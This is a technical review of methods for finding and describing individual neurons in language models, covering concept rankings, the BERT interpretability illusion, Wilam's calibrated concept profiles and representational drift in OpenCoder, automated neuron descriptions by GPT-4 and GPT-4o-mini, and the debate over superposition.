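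This is a plausible explanation for the pattern in GPT-2. The blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) measured the length of the residual-stream vector in a range of models and found that it usually grows steadily with depth. In DistilGPT2 and the small GPT-2, it grew faster than exponentially. The length also grows with depth in newer models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 language models from nine families and describes growth by orders of magnitude.

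In GPT-2, the share of top-ranked neurons rises with every layer, from 0% in the embedding layer to 5.6% in layer 1 and 11.4% in layer 11. It then falls to 0.8% in layer 12, compared with the 7.7% that an even spread would give each layer. Information about places is unlikely to vanish in the layer that produces the model's answer. A difference in scale would explain the drop. GPT-2 normalises the output of its last layer, as a Hugging Face forum user points out in *Last layer hidden state*. If the activations were recorded after that step, the last layer would have lost the advantage of its larger values.

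The figures for DistilGPT2 are inconsistent. Before pruning, the last layer has 25.8% of the top-ranked neurons in the table for concept pruning but 7.0% in the table for random pruning. If the "before" and "after" columns of the concept pruning table were swapped, the two figures would nearly agree, at 7.8% and 7.0%, and the pattern would match GPT-2's. But the last layer's share would then have risen after retraining, while the paper reports that it fell.

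Scale is a weaker explanation for DistilBERT. BERT-type models normalise the vector at the end of every layer, and *Peri-LN* (2025) found that their activation variance stays roughly constant with depth, while it grows in GPT-2-type models. The larger share in DistilBERT's last two layers may therefore be real. Training on names could cause it, since the last layers have to separate names from other words. However, normalisation controls the spread of the whole vector, so individual neurons can still differ in scale. Dividing each mean difference by the neuron's own spread and ranking again would show how much of the pattern remains.

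### The cost of looking at every neuron

Lo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing saliency with individual neurons is "not scalable if one wishes to carefully analyze many neurons at once". At one minute per neuron, checking all of DistilBERT would take about 90 hours, which is tedious but possible. The 442,368 hidden units of Qwen3-8B would take about 7,400 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work, and Mistral-Large, the largest model mentioned so far, would take about 20 years. Language models can now write the descriptions instead, which saves labour, but the descriptions may be wrong.

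Checking a random sample takes much less time. If 300 neurons chosen at random from the part of the ranking that matters all passed a check, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of that part would fail it. Checking 300 neurons takes five hours, however large the model is. If only six were checked and all passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at the same confidence level. Lo and colleagues don't say how they chose their six, and only one of those neurons came from the top 100.

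Sampling makes the number of neurons manageable, but the check must still be sound. Whoever reads the lists should not know which neurons ranked high, because a reader can easily find a few places in almost any list of names. Including lists from random neurons would also help show how often they look just as convincing.

### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues) included controls of this kind. The study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and the study used the marker's final-layer vector to represent the sentence. A neuron is one of this vector's 768 coordinates.

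For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten sentences from one dataset that activated it most. Two annotators then decided whether the ten had anything in common, such as a topic, a word or a grammatical form. They also judged the top ten sentences for random directions, which are random mixtures of all 768 coordinates, and sets of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were random or top-activating.

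| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since random sentences rarely had any, but they depended on the dataset. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Its top Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and in its top passages from novels, characters took objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

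The random directions are the more serious problem for anyone checking a ranking by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that a convincing description in this setting does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. It also notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 25 sets, the 95% interval for the neurons is roughly 61% to 91%, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The gap between either group and the random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

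Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the ten towns furthest to the north-east of a country may share a dialect, and so may the ten furthest to the south, but this doesn't mean that either direction represents a dialect. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the extreme end of a direction differ between datasets. Annotators' habits added some noise, as one annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

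The study concerns sentence vectors in BERT before any further training, so its figures don't carry over directly to single tokens in DistilBERT. But Lo and colleagues' lists could also depend on the dataset. They compared top tokens across different parts of their data, but those parts are likely to share the dataset's peculiarities.

### Top examples and averages test different claims

Even with perfect lists, top tokens would not test the claim that the ranking makes. Ranking by mean difference is about the average over all place names and all other words. A list of top tokens is about the few inputs with the most extreme activations. The two can give opposite results. Take 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of which are place names:

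| | Activation on place names | Activation on other words | Mean difference | Places in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 10 on 20 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0 on all | 0.2 | 20 |
| Neuron B | 2 on all | 10 on 20 tokens, 0 on the rest | About 2.0 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to only 2% of place names, but its list contains nothing else. Neuron B responds to every place name, yet none appear in its list. A reader checking by hand would accept A and reject B, while the ranking puts B far above A. The neuron with "Burger" and "Alignment" in its list could be like B, so its list doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. A list full of place names would not have proved the ranking right either, because the neuron could have been like A.

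According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the usual check with top examples measures only recall, the share of a neuron's high activations that the description covers. Neuron A passes because the check ignores inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

### Sampling the whole activation range

The alternative is to look at inputs from every level of a neuron's activation. For neuron B, a sample of tokens with activations near 2 would contain only place names, and a sample with the highest activations would show the other words it responds to. For neuron A, a sample with the lowest activations would include many place names that it misses.

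Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar check using word counts. They sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. If the groups were in random order, a steady trend would appear 1 time in 60, or 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but by chance that would happen for about one pair in 13 million. Some neurons therefore have a meaning that holds across datasets, although it wasn't apparent from the top ten sentences. Most of the words involved were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are".

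People can also make sense of weaker activations, at least in sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked people to find the one example in a group that did not activate a feature. They were right 78% of the time when the other examples came from the highest tenth of the feature's activations. Accuracy was up to 20% lower for the weakest activations, but it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that when a feature responds to several things, its description depends on which of them appear among the top examples. Its method samples from the whole range of activations and groups the examples by what caused the activation.

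Checking the whole range is expensive when people have to supply the labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that measuring the correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept across an entire image dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and description. A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because a concept present in 1 image out of 1,000 will usually be missing from a sample of 300. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images. At that rate, a single rater labeling 1,000 images with one true example would wrongly mark about 130 others as examples.

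Their solution is importance sampling. An image-text model estimates which images show the concept, and raters mostly see images that have a high activation and probably show it. Each rating is weighted to correct for the uneven selection, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts one-tenth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. A better way of combining the raters' answers saved another factor of 5 and brought the cost down to about $4 per pair. At that price, checking one description for every hidden unit of Qwen3-8B would still cost about $1.8 million, assuming text costs the same to rate as images.

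For place names, most of this work is avoidable. The tokens are already labelled, so a program can compute the share of place names at each activation level for all 5,376 neurons. People need to read tokens only to find what the labels don't cover, such as whether the other tokens at the same level are names of people, capitalised words or something nobody thought to label. Reading twenty tokens from each tenth of the activation range would mean 200 per neuron, which is practical for a random sample of neurons but not for the whole model.

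## Measuring how repeatable a ranking is: Python constructs in OpenCoder

Reading the top tokens of a highly ranked neuron is of little use if a different sample of inputs would have ranked other neurons highest. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to loops in which a model keeps repeating itself. The top 100 neurons from two recordings of such loops overlapped by only 8% to 21% on average. Each ranking came from a single recording, so averaging over many would probably have increased the overlap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report a similar problem in searches for circuits, which are groups of components that produce a behaviour together. Small changes to the input data or settings led to very different circuits.

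In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam complains that readers can't judge differences between existing neuron rankings, because the rankings come without a unit, a noise level or a description of the population their inputs were drawn from. For example, the top 100 neurons at two points in a model's training might have 60 in common. If rankings from two samples of prompts at the same point would also share 60, the overlap is no evidence that the model has changed, but if they would share 95, the model has changed a lot.

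Wilam's method has six steps: generate controlled prompts, compare average activations, put the differences in a common unit, measure the noise, run a set of checks, and only then compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The concepts are Python constructs, meaning grammar such as the `for` loop and built-in names such as `len`. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which Huang, Cheng and colleagues trained on code in 607 programming languages (*OpenCoder*, 2024). A neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP block. The model has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in total.

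### Three sets of prompts

For each construct, a program writes two sets of prompts. Set A contains the construct in its role, such as a working `for` loop. Set B contains the same word outside that role, such as in a comment, a string or a longer name. All constructs share Set C, which is ordinary code.

Sets A and B have 720 prompts each. The program puts each of eight basic versions of the construct, called cores, in 90 different surroundings. Variable names, nesting and neighbouring statements appear about as often as they do in 253,398 public Python files. Wilam used these files because OpenCoder's training data was not released, although Huang and colleagues describe it as reproducible.

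The score is the average on set A minus the average on set B, after each activation has been restated in units of the neuron's own spread on set C:

$$s_n = \operatorname{mean}_A(z_n) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z_n), \qquad z_n = \frac{x_n - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $x_n$ is the neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are its mean and standard deviation on set C. Three made-up neurons show what each set contributes:

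| | Mean on A | Mean on B | Spread on C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 has the largest raw difference but ranks below neuron 1, so the unit removes Probeless's scale problem. Neuron 3 responds to the word `for` wherever it occurs, and set B cancels that response.

The spread also depends on the position in the prompt. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contains. Wilam therefore computes a separate mean and spread for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token types and five parts of the prompt.

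### The noise unit

The 147,456 scores for a construct form its profile. To find out how much a profile varies by chance, Wilam generates all the prompts twice, with the same cores but new surroundings, and compares the two profiles by their cosine, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The distance between them is the noise unit:

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

If the two profiles have a cosine of 0.98, the noise unit is √0.04, or 0.20. This is the distance that new surroundings produce when the model hasn't changed. If the profiles from two checkpoints have a cosine of 0.90, the distance between them is √0.20, or 0.45, which is about 2.2 noise units. The 2.2 is a ratio of distances, not a number of standard deviations, so it can't be converted to a significance level. In OpenCoder, the median cosine between the two profiles was 0.986.

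For a simpler comparison, Wilam takes the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, and calls them the construct's carrier set. The overlap is the share of one set's neurons that are also in the other. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.05, or about 369 neurons. The carrier sets from the two draws of prompts overlap by 0.84, so about 1,200 carriers change when only the construct's surroundings change. An overlap of 0.84 is an IoU of about 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.7 below which Cavus and colleagues flag a set of neurons as unstable.

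There are other ways to take this variation into account. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples an existing dataset, which requires no new inputs, and checks whether a neuron gets the same concept label each time. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each neuron's average contribution to its module's output and ranks neurons by the lower end of the plausible range. A neuron with an average of 2 and a margin of 0.3 scores 1.7, so it ranks above one with an average of 3 and a margin of 2, which scores 1.

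### Nineteen exclusions and nine checks

Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and excluded 19 before ranking any neurons, because they failed a test of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A construct passes if its first token is the same in at least 80% of the prompts in both sets. Many operators failed because the tokenizer merges symbols with their neighbours. Function definitions failed because `def` is a different token when a space precedes it. The exclusions therefore don't indicate whether the model has neurons for these constructs.

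Nine further checks test the method on this particular model:

| Check | Constructs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws give the same profile | 188 | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts needed | 31 | Typically 56 of 720 for a cosine of 0.99 |
| Effect of prompt length | 31 | More than 5% of neurons affected for 8 constructs |
| Effect of a different mix of prompts | 188 | Median shift of 2.34 noise units |
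| Width of the error margins | 188 | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Same neighbouring statements in A and B | 8 | Not achieved |
| Larger than a profile from shuffled labels | 31 | Passed by all 31 |
| Larger than a profile from two halves of one set | 31 | Passed by all 31 |
| Effect of the minimum allowed spread | 188 | At most 0.035 noise units |

Only the two comparisons with meaningless profiles can block a reading. In one, Wilam shuffles the A and B labels, which should leave almost no difference between the averages. In the other, both averages come from halves of the same set. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles and 12.8 times as large as that of the split-half profiles. Both comparisons need the activations for each prompt, which Wilam stored for only 31 constructs, so the other 138 in the study were not tested this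 way.

The margins are too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation for the profiles. But these two checks would also pass if sets A and B differed in something other than the construct's role. The other seven checks have no pass mark, and Wilam uses them to state which comparisons are safe.

### A different recipe gives different neurons

The noise unit covers only the variation from drawing new surroundings with the same recipe. When Wilam reweighted the prompts, as if some kinds of code were more common and others rarer, a typical construct's profile moved by more than two noise units. The profile stayed within one unit for only 4 of the 188 constructs.

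Neighbouring statements also affect the profile. For eight compound statements, including `for`, `with` and `try`, sets A and B differ in which other constructs appear nearby. Wilam could correct this for only two of them, and the correction moved the profile by 2.95 noise units for `for` and 5.50 for `with`.

The baseline also affects the result. When it included fewer than 20 kinds of position, the carrier sets overlapped the original ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the version. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs, this overlap was lower than the overlap between sets from two draws of the prompts. Two researchers with different recipes could therefore both report highly repeatable rankings and still disagree about which neurons are carriers. Wilam argues only that a ranking should come with a description of its recipe, not that one recipe is correct.

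### What comes before the word

OpenCoder predicts text from left to right, so at the word `for`, these neurons can respond only to that word and the code before it. The eight cores of the `for` loop differ in what the loop runs over and what its body does, but this code comes later and can't affect the activations at `for`. At that point, sets A and B differ mostly in whether `for` starts a line of code or sits inside a comment, string or name.

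A neuron that is more active in working code than in comments and strings could thus score well for many constructs without responding to loops in particular. As with the "politician" neuron, the problem is that the contrast set is too different from the concept. But such neurons can't account for most of the ranking, because the carrier sets of two constructs typically overlap by only 0.13.

The overlaps also help distinguish the effect of a word from the effect of its role. `for` can start a loop or appear inside a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list. The carrier sets for these two roles overlap by about 0.26, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the word. The tokenizer has two unrelated tokens for a loop's `for`, one for indented code and one for unindented. Their carrier sets overlap by 0.49, well above chance but well below the roughly 0.84 overlap between two draws of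 the same prompts. The ranking therefore reflects both the role and the exact token.

### A network that has learned nothing

To see how much of the repeatability comes from the prompts alone, Wilam ran the same procedure on two copies of OpenCoder with random weights:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two draws | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Overlap of the two carrier sets | 0.28 | 0.84 |

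An overlap of 0.28 is more than five times the chance level of 0.05, even though this network has learned nothing about Python. Random weights still turn different text into different activations, and the two sets of prompts differ in systematic ways. Researchers who compared the overlap only with chance could mistake it for evidence that the network had learned about Python.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test of this kind. The test applies an interpretability method to $B$ randomised networks and counts the number $k$ that do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, so it can't be lower than 1/3 with two randomised networks, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. However, the two untrained copies of OpenCoder gave almost the same results as each other, and both were far from the trained model.

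A linear probe is much less informative here. Its median accuracy at telling set A from set B was 0.65 in the untrained network, 0.998 at the first checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. Once accuracy is at its maximum for nearly every construct, it can't be used to detect further changes in the model.

### Carriers that never settle

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, had already tracked how a ranking of neurons by average precision changed as the multilingual model BLOOM-560M trained. Before training, the first layer had the most expert neurons, since a random network can identify a concept only by the words in the sentence. Later in training, many were in deeper layers, and about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept were the same in any two languages. When they artificially activated the experts found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes,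 the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish at training step 10,000 and in English at step 400,000.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the carrier sets through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. None of the 169 sets stopped changing, although Wilam had predicted in writing, before looking at the data, that most would.

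The turnover of a carrier set is the share of its neurons that have left by a later checkpoint. New surroundings alone produce a turnover of 0.16, so Wilam subtracts that. For the first two checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart, 0.54 remained. These are the medians for the first and last pairs in each period:

| Period (tokens) | Steps between checkpoints | First pair | Last pair |
|---|---|---|---|
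| 4 to 84 billion | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 84 billion to 2 trillion | 20,000–30,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 84 billion to 2 trillion | 50,000–100,000 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The change slows but stays well above the noise. With the 0.16 added back to the last figure, about half of a carrier set is replaced over 50,000 to 100,000 steps, even late in training. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end.

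In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than it differed between the two draws of prompts. The whole profile, which has no cutoff, also kept changing, so neurons crossing the 5% line by a tiny amount are not the main cause of the turnover. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of other neurons that were outside the set at the same time. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons.

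A flaw in the measurement at first made twelve constructs appear to settle at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Turnover depends on the gap between the two checkpoints being compared. Near the end of training, only the nearest comparison point was left, because the others would have fallen after training stopped, so neurons had less time to leave the set. Wilam corrected the rule for detecting a settled set, then tested it by adding artificial settling to the data. The new rule found more than 99% of abrupt cases but none of the gradual ones placed at 1 trillion tokens or later, so slow, late settling remains possible.

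Dividing by the spread can also make a response seem to grow when it has shrunk. Suppose a neuron's raw response to a construct falls from 4 to 2 during training while its spread on ordinary code falls from 2 to 0.8. Its score then rises from 2 to 2.5. In OpenCoder, the overall size of the response rose for 144 of 169 constructs in standardised units but fell for 148 in raw units. The standardised score is suitable for choosing neurons at one checkpoint, but not for judging whether a response has grown.

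Other neurons look more stable. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in a separately trained copy of the model. Over 80% of them still had such a match 100,000 steps later. The two results are compatible, because a neuron can behave much the same on text in general while its response to one construct drops out of the top 5%.

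OpenCoder's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was constant for most of this period. When it fell in a final phase, turnover slowed for all 169 constructs, but the mix of training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear. A finished model's neurons don't change unless someone trains it further, but a list of neurons from one checkpoint may be wrong for another.

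### Removing the carriers

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable even if the network ignores every neuron in it. To test whether OpenCoder uses the carriers, Wilam set them to zero and measured the loss at places where the grammar determines or strongly constrains what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Only 16 constructs have such places. The table compares removing the carriers with removing random sets of the same size:

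| Tokens of training | Median extra loss | Constructs with extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 lowers the probability of the right token by about a third. The largest effect, for `try`, was 5.95, which divides the probability by almost 400. The intact model's loss at these places hardly changed after 84 billion tokens, so the model came to depend more on the current carriers without getting much better at the task.

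Wilam also removed the old carriers, those found at 84 billion tokens, from the final model. The extra loss was 0.14, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set can't be distinguished from a random one. Removing it may still have had some effect, but the extra loss was 0.28 smaller than for the current set.

This is reasonable evidence that the carriers as a group matter more than random neurons. The evidence is weaker for individual constructs, since only 8 of the 16 carrier sets did more damage at the end than any of 320 random sets. It can't confirm that any individual neuron matters, because each test removes 7,373 at once. It also doesn't show that the carriers are specific to their construct. They tend to belong to many carrier sets, so removing them may do more general damage than removing random neurons. One could test this by removing the `try` carriers and measuring the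 loss on `for`, as Tang and colleagues did with languages.

### From Python to ordinary language

Wilam studies one training run of one model with 1.5 billion parameters and presents no results for a second model. The tokenizer test has also been run on Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of the 188 constructs pass, though the set that passes differs from OpenCoder's.

The prompts are also unlike real programs. They are valid Python, with a median length of 55 tokens, but the generator fills in variable names at random, so a loop about biology may do nothing sensible. Wilam hasn't compared the results with real code. The two draws can't reveal this difference because both come from the same generator.

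Python is unusually well suited to the method because its grammar has a fixed list of constructs and a parser can decide without error whether a given `for` is a loop. In ordinary language, a program would have to label each word, and it would make mistakes. Set B would also be harder to build. For place names, it could include people called Paris or Chelsea, but most place names have no common second use. For French, it would need words that are spelled the same in another language, such as "pain" and "chat" in English, and these are a small and unusual part of the vocabulary.

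## Having language models describe every neuron: from GPT-2 to Qwen3.6

Each ranking so far needed inputs labelled for its concept, so a new concept needs new labels. The alternative is to describe every neuron in words once, then search the descriptions for any concept that comes up later. This takes hundreds of thousands of descriptions, too many for people to write, so a language model writes them. It reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a phrase such as "days of the week".

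Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. In their study and the others below, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block.

### Scoring a description

A fluent description can still be wrong, so Bills and colleagues tested how well each one predicts its neuron's activations. As Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 describes the neuron from the 20 that activate it most. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator, using only the description and a text to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

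Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on "Monday", 4 on "May" and 0 on two other words. The simulator, given the description "days of the week", predicts 10 on "Monday" and 0 on the other three words. The correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is 0.87, even though the description doesn't cover "May", one of the two words that activate the neuron.

Most real scores were far lower. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. OpenAI's announcement reports that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these were not very interesting. The method worked less well on larger models, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

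Bills and colleagues also looked for directions, or mixtures of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. One would expect such a gap if concepts don't line up with neurons. But the comparison favours the directions, because the search adjusted each one to raise its score while the neurons stayed fixed.

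A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a description captures what the neuron contributes to the model's output. To measure that, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{sim}}$, with the change from replacing the activations with their average, $D_{\text{mean}}$:

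$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the average changes the predictions by 0.010 and the simulation changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### The best descriptions on a harder test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. On average, only 64% of these phrases activated the neuron. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated each neuron,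 and only 50% of those fit the description. Among the 300 neurons, those with higher original scores did no better on the new test.

The original test was so easy that it could miss such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The test uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the test can only reveal the mistake if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1 in 1,000 texts contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

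Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons influence the model's answers. For instance, while the model completed "The year after 2023 is", they could replace the activation of a neuron for years with its activation on a different input, and check whether the answer changed to match that input. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output. This finding is weaker than their finding of errors in the descriptions, because other neurons may compensate for the change.

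### Five cents a neuron

Choi and colleagues made the descriptions better and cheaper. For each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are gated, they described the strong positive and strong negative activations separately. The two can be related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones on words such as "east" and "eastern".

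They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. The trained model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama, and the best was chosen using a simulator. Having several candidates matters because their quality varies so much. Five candidates for one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The top-scoring candidate was about word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

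For comparison, a human expert spent 3.6 minutes per neuron describing 100 of them. These are the average scores:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on automatic descriptions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Not trained for the task | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the trained simulator may have learned to draw conclusions from a description's wording that a person would not. This can't explain the whole advantage, because the automatic descriptions keep a small lead with the untrained simulator. But a description can score as well as an expert's and still be wrong. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activations, and 20 of the 25 texts used to test each description were among those that activate the neuron most.

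### From a concept to its neurons

With a database of neuron descriptions, a researcher can start from a concept rather than a neuron, typing "reinforcement learning" to get a list of neurons with matching descriptions. Choi and colleagues built an interface for this, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used descriptions to help choose neurons for safety tests. The search needs no labelled inputs and works even for concepts nobody had in mind when the descriptions were written.

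Errors in the descriptions matter more when searching for a concept's neurons, because most neurons have nothing to do with any given concept. Suppose 100 of Llama's neurons respond to a concept and half of their descriptions mention it, while 0.1% of the other neurons' descriptions mention it wrongly. The search then returns 50 correct neurons and about 459 wrong ones, so only about a tenth of the results are right. It also misses the other 50 neurons that respond to the concept.

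The results are also ranked by how well the wording matches, which may not reflect how strongly the neurons respond. A researcher can correct the ranking and remove false matches by testing the neurons on labelled text with one of the scores from earlier sections. This takes much less computation than scoring the whole model, but it can't recover neurons that the search missed. The search will miss some because their descriptions cover only what activates them, rather than their effect on the output. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron that adds "John" to the model's output, but Choi and colleagues' description of it doesn't mention the name.

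### The case against superposition

The usual explanation for poor descriptions was that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in an October 2026 essay. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable as they are.

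A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two. The essay's main estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By the most generous measure in the 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. The model, the tools and the criteria have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

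Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough pointer. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting the weaker responses makes the neuron look broader, though still understandable.

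Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata tested this on versions of InceptionV1, an older image network, that had an improved architecture and differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures. One neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. With the same size and training data, the improved architecture also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

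The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic got that way through recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

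People can find a link between almost any two topics once they expect one, so a fair test would include groups that mix inputs from different neurons. Raters would then try to pick out the real groups, whose inputs all activate the same neuron, without being told which they are. Any general account must also explain cases like the polysemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron's function may not match a concept that someone wants to search for. The "diy" neuron could rank high both for words containing "iy" and for home repairs without responding only to either. Anyone using a ranking would still need to check what else its top neurons respond to.

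Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons in different ways. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. This removes one reason to train a sparse autoencoder, but sparsity alone doesn't make a neuron's meaning easy to describe.

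### How many neurons matter at once

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total.

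For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall by about 6%. Most weak activations therefore contribute little, at least on average. But a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so the test doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

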